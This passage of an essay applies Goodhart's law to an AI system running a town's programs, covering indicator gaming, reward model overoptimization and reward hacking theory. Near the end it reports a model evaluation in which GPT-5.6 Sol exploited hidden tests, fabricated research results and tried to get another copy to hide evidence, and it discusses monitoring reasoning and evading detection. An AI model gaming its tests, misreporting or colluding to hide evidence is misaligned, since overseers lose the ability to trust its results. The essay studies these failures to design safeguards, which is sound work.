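The town could instead keep its minimums and use the count only to compare the plans that meet them. If the playground closes, a resident can reach fewer states, so her score falls even if the town's index has no column for play. The fall may be only a few hundredths of a bit, too little to stop a system from closing the playground for a larger gain elsewhere, but a council that checked which states had disappeared, as well as the total, would notice the loss.

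## What happens to the indicators once a system is optimizing them?

The town's minimums and its count of options both rest on figures such as turnout and test scores, which a system that runs the town's programs can change. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in the context of British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government uses it as a means of control. An indicator can also be wrong before anyone optimizes it, as when the hospital software that predicted spending misjudged Black patients. Optimization adds further errors, even to an indicator that was accurate when the designer chose it.

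*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies.

### Lucky scores

If the town tries many policies and measures political voice after each with a small survey, every score is the true level plus an error. A system that picks the policy with the highest score is partly selecting for errors that happened to raise the score. This is regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid it.

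The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the true levels vary around their average, let the errors vary around zero by the same amount, and let both follow independent normal distributions (bell curves). A policy then scores 4 points above average. Those 4 points are the policy's true advantage plus its error. Because the two have the same distribution, each accounts for 2 of the points on average, so we should expect the policy to be only 2 points better than average. If *V* is the variance of the true levels and *W* the variance of the errors, the general formula is

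expected true gain = measured gain × *V* / (*V* + *W*)

A measured gain of 4 corresponds to an average true gain of 1 if the variance of the errors is three times that of the true levels, and to an average true gain of 3 if it is one third.

This doesn't change the order of policies that the town measures in the same way, since the policy with the higher score still has the higher expected value. It does matter when some columns are more reliable than others. A measured gain of 3 in health, with an error variance a quarter of *V*, is worth 2.4, more than the 4 points of voice are worth. It also matters for minimums. If districts average 36 for voice and one of them scores 42, its true level is probably about 39, below the minimum of 40 that it seems to meet. The town can correct for this by shrinking every score before it applies the minimum. Because such a correction is possible, *Embedded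 Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

The correction depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normal errors produce only a weak effect. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the measure and the goal can even be negatively correlated among the highest scores. Typing mistakes can cause such errors. If one record in 1,000 has an extra zero, about ten of 10,000 programs will have absurdly high scores, and a system choosing the highest score will pick one of them. That program is probably no better than average, and a system that compared fewer programs would have done better.

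### Patterns that break

A pattern can also be real but hold only over the range in which people observed it. Suppose schools in the region teach for four to six hours a day, and pupils' learning is 10 × hours − hours²/2. Learning is 32 at four hours and 42 at six, so a designer who fits a straight line concludes that each extra hour adds 5 points. The designer would therefore predict 82 points for a fourteen-hour day. The true figure is 42, the same as for six hours, because learning peaks at ten hours and then falls. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. A town that compared only existing schools would not notice the problem, because none of them teaches for more than six hours.

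Causal Goodhart occurs when the system acts on the indicator and so breaks its link with the goal. Children in homes with many books tend to read well, partly because parents who read buy books and read to their children. If the system sends a box of books to every home, the number of books rises but reading may hardly change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in taking tests. That skill was one reason why pupils who did well on one test also did well on another. After the training, only other factors link the two scores, so their correlation is likely to be lower.

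Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with goals of their own, such as a clinic or school that the town pays by results. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

### Five ways to handle turnout

Some ways of raising an indicator particularly endanger capabilities, because the indicator usually measures a functioning. Suppose a town has 1,000 names on its electoral roll, 500 people who can get to a polling station, and 350 who vote. The table shows how different plans affect turnout.

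| What the system does | Able to vote | Voting | Names on the roll | Recorded turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 350 | 1,000 | 35% |
| Adds bus routes | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Fines people who could vote and don't | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Strikes off people who can't get there | 500 | 350 | 500 | 70% |
| Adds 350 false votes to the record | 500 | 350 | 1,000 | 70% |

Only the buses make anyone more able to vote. The fine takes away 150 people's option of staying at home and does nothing for the 500 who are stuck. Striking names off the roll produces the same turnout as the buses, and so do the false votes. The buses are also by far the most expensive of these plans.

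The system could remove a choice without a fine, by sending reminders until people gave in, or by signing residents up for council meetings and making them telephone to cancel. Defaults like this are harder to judge than compulsion, because some of them remove obstacles. An unrequested postal ballot makes voting easier, and a resident who doesn't want it can throw it away. The difference is how hard it is to refuse. The town could count a refused offer as evidence that the resident had the option. The system would then have no reason to press her, but it might make offers that people are sure to refuse.

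Compulsion is sometimes justified, and Nussbaum makes an exception for children's schooling. But a system that maximizes attendance can't distinguish a primary school from an adult education class.

Leaving out the people with the lowest scores raises almost any average. If nine pupils score 60 and one scores 10, the mean is 55, and expelling the weakest pupil raises it to 60. The geometric mean starts at about 50, so the same expulsion raises it by almost 10 points instead of 5. A rule that gives more weight to the worst-off therefore gives a stronger incentive to stop counting them. Minimum thresholds have the same weakness, because a resident removed from the register no longer counts as falling below them.

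### Where the effort goes

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why pay that depends on a measure draws people away from work that nobody measures. A simple version of their model has a teacher who will work 40 hours a week for her salary. She divides the hours between basic skills, which a test measures, and curiosity, which no test measures, in whatever way the school asks. The school then offers her a small bonus for each point on the test. Teaching basic skills is no harder for her than teaching curiosity, and it now earns her more, so she spends all 40 hours on basic skills. A smaller bonus would have the same effect. If the school wants her to teach both, it does better to pay no bonus. Real teachers usually care about their pupils, so a small bonus will move only some of their hours from curiosity to basic skills.

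Combining several measures in an index doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the town's staff start from policy A (health 70, schooling 60, political voice 45) and could spend an hour in any of these ways.

| Use of an hour | Points gained | Gain in the plain average | Gain in the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassifying illnesses as mild | 0.5 health, on paper | 0.17 | 0.24% |
| Treating patients | 0.25 health | 0.08 | 0.12% |
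| Tutoring pupils | 0.2 schooling | 0.07 | 0.11% |
| Holding public meetings | 0.1 voice | 0.03 | 0.07% |

Under either mean, every hour goes to the paperwork. Meetings would overtake it in the plain average only if voice had more than five times the weight of health. The geometric mean gives more credit for raising a low score, but tutoring would become the better use of an hour only if recorded health passed 150, and the scale stops at 100. When recorded health reaches 100, the staff will look for the quickest way to raise the schooling score.

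Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of weaker incentives doesn't carry over directly to an AI system. A smaller bonus leaves more room for a teacher's other motives, but if a system only maximizes its score, multiplying the score by a tenth doesn't change which action scores highest. The designer has to limit the search or add something that competes with the score, such as a penalty for departing from how people already do the work.

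### Hospitals in England and classrooms in Chicago

People who work to targets have used most of these routes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the targets that the English health service set in the early 2000s, when managers could lose their jobs for missing them. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. Much of that was probably real progress, but some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident reports linked the delays to 25 patients losing their vision over two years. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift from unmeasured work to measured work.

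To find Chicago teachers who had changed pupils' answers on standardized tests, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched for classrooms with suspicious runs of identical answers and large gains that vanished the following year. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Their method would miss careful cheating, so the true figure could be higher. Most teachers apparently didn't cheat, although many could have. Conscience and fear of being caught must have held some of them back, but a designer can't assume that an optimizer has either.

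### Training against a reward model

Developers ran into the same problem with chatbots, which they train to give answers that score highly on a reward model, a program fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the gold standard. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. When they then optimized a chatbot's answers against a small model, the small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

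One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The gold score then followed the formula

gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Half the distance already brings three-quarters of the largest possible gain. If the peak came at 60,000 answers, for example, the formula implies that the best of 32 would be three-quarters as good. So stopping much too early costs little, and going much too far has no limit to its cost.

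Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms to interpret the curve. With normally distributed errors, lucky scores alone would only have slowed the rise, so something else must have caused the fall. They attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism, because the optimized answers became unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, a model that has seen longer answers do better within a normal range may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Reward models with more parameters or more training data withstood optimization better. The experiment couldn't capture errors in the gold standard itself, which matter a good deal if that standard represents people's actual judgement. Nor did it capture the adversarial mechanism, since the researchers thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a measure.

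### Cheating on a test of ability

By 2026 that last limitation no longer applied. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR usually measures a system's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

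The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described models' abilities in AI research as improving and getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that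 OpenAI's documentation for the model also acknowledges cases of it "fabricating research results".

METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model. Software tests also give a model unusual access to its scorer. A town's system would have similar access only if it could write to the electoral roll or the clinics' records, but a planner that manages those programs would normally be able to. The four-line table of staff hours showed how much it could gain by changing the records.

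### When a proxy can't be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when an incomplete indicator can be safe to optimize. They call a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true goal, unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, because any increase in it is worth at least 1 point to the owner, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point.

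This safety disappears if the robot can choose its actions at random. Compare cleaning only the kitchen with a 50% chance of cleaning only the attic. The proxy scores these 0 and 0.5, while the owner scores them 1 and 0.5, so their rankings are reversed. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomized strategy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks strategies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every strategy the same score. The same applies to a town's budget, because the system can divide it into any fractions. If the town limits the system to a fixed list of plans, at least one useful unhackable proxy exists, but the designer would have to know the true reward to recognize it.

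The condition is very demanding, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It rules out a proxy if any possible step could go wrong, even one the system would never take. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a weaker condition in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy hackable only if maximizing it does worse on the true goal than a base strategy does. In a traffic simulation where the true goal is to keep total commuting time low, for example, the base strategy could be typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that proxies corrected with its feedback method aren't hackable in this sense. For the town, the base strategy would be its present policies, and the system would be guaranteed to leave the town no worse off overall. A resident could still lose the vote unless the true goal ruled that out.

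### The case against maximizing proxies

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes a more general argument.

1. Maximizing a proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to its lowest possible level.
2. It is bad if everything the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level.
3. So maximizing a proxy is bad.

Step 1 is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods. Neth gives a better defence of step 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition holds only if there is no limit to how bad things can get, which Neth finds implausible. It also guarantees harm only if some omitted good can fall far enough. Neth replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted good is now above its lowest level and that every achievable state with that good at its lowest is worse than the present. If this condition holds, a system that keeps maximizing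 the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

The new condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a common scale, and Neth notes that the ranking can be incomplete. Someone who agrees with Nussbaum that capabilities are incommensurable could accept the condition by judging that a town with no friendship or play would be worse than today's town, however healthy and well schooled its people were.

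Neth presents the result as a dilemma. A measure that captured everything we value would be too complicated to write down, while any measure simple enough to use would fail when maximized. He applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to policies that aim only at economic growth.

The best reply is that the argument is about where a process ends up if it is left unattended, and it doesn't have to be. Neth says that his results hold only in the long run and that proxies often improve things for a while. He also shows that a lower bound can prevent the bad outcome. In his example, the true value is the sum of two goods, *x* and *y*, and limited resources keep 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> from exceeding 20. The system maximizes only *x*. If it starts with 3 of each good, it ends with about 4.25 of *x* and no *y*, which is a lower total. If it starts with 2 of each, it ends at the same point,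 but the total rises slightly.

The town could deliberately create such a bound by setting a minimum for *y*. The table shows where a system that starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, would end up.

| Floor under *y* | Final *x* | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 3.84 | 6.34 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |

The best possible total is 6.64. With a floor of 2.5 on *y*, the system gets close to that total even though it still attaches no value to *y*. The designer only has to know whether *y* has fallen below the floor, which is often much easier than knowing what *y* is worth compared with *x*. Neth also considers the loss involved in finding and maximizing the true value. In this example, with the floor at 2.5, the proxy is the better choice if that loss is more than 0.3.

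That answers Neth when people know that a good matters but can't measure it well. It doesn't protect a good that nobody has thought of. It also assumes that the floor holds, but a system under pressure might keep a playground officially open while locking its gate.

### Several measures, and measures out of reach

Using several indicators for each capability reduces the effect of lucky scores, because independent errors tend to cancel out. In the example where a measured gain of 4 was worth 2, the same gain in the average of four indicators with independent errors would be worth 3.2. This doesn't work if the errors have a common source. If average health, school attendance and turnout were all calculated from one register, removing the sickest residents from it would raise all three, and their agreement would make the improvement look more convincing. Neth adds that a set of proxies can still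 leave out whatever nobody can measure.

It is better to check the system with figures it can't influence. In 2002 Chicago gave more than 100 classrooms a second, supervised test, choosing many of them by Jacob and Levitt's method. Scores fell sharply in the classes suspected of cheating, while classes with good teachers kept almost all their gains. The second test worked because the teachers couldn't touch the answer sheets. METR's hidden tests were also supposed to be out of reach, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached some of them. A town that holds back a survey as a check therefore has to keep it with people and on computers the system can't reach.

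Changing the measure regularly is a milder version of the same idea. Gao and colleagues calculate that training new reward models on fresh data *k* times along the way would raise the final gold score in proportion to log *k*, so going from one model to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new model is as good as the first. By their calculation, retraining wouldn't remove lucky scores, because every new model would have them too.

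### Stopping in time

If the true value rises and then falls, the system should stop near the top. Neth suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, then building a better proxy and starting again. People would only need to notice whether the true value is rising or falling, not measure it. But he concedes that this can be hard, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. For example, a change to primary schools may take fifteen years to show up in adults' lives, and yearly reviews would keep approving it until then.

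Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. Gao and colleagues did predict their curve well, using a formula fitted on up to 1,000 answers to predict results up to 60,000. But they had the gold standard to measure against, and a town has nothing comparable for political voice. The argument therefore holds for the town, although it doesn't determine where the limit should be.

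The usual way to restrain training is to penalize the system for moving away from its original behaviour, but Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments this worked no better than stopping early. For the town, a simple limit on how much of the budget the system can move in a year would serve the same purpose, though it would slow down good changes too. The shape of Gao and colleagues' curve suggests that the limit would be worth the delay, since half the distance brought three-quarters of the gain, but nobody knows whether a town's curve has that shape.

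### Asking the people behind the figures

Residents know things the records don't contain, and they usually gain nothing from a false score, unlike a school or clinic the town pays by results. An audit could draw addresses at random, ask whoever lives there whether they could vote if they wanted to, and offer a lift to those who say they couldn't. This would expose both the shortened roll and the false votes. It would also catch fairly rare failures. If 2% of residents have lost the vote, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

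People's answers to an audit will have the faults of any survey of capabilities. For example, people who gave up on politics long ago may say that nothing is stopping them from taking part. An audit is therefore better at detecting what the system has recently taken away than at measuring how much people are able to do.

The other possible auditor is a program that reads the system's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and credited this partly to OpenAI not training the model to make its reasoning look better. METR says it might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported include attempts by the model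 to tell another copy of itself to hide the evidence.

Interviews with residents don't depend on the system's reasoning being honest, but the system could still choose whom the interviewers visit, or an assistant that residents use every day could influence what they say. To prevent this, the town would have to keep the address list and the choice of interviewers out of the system's control, and ask some of the questions face to face.
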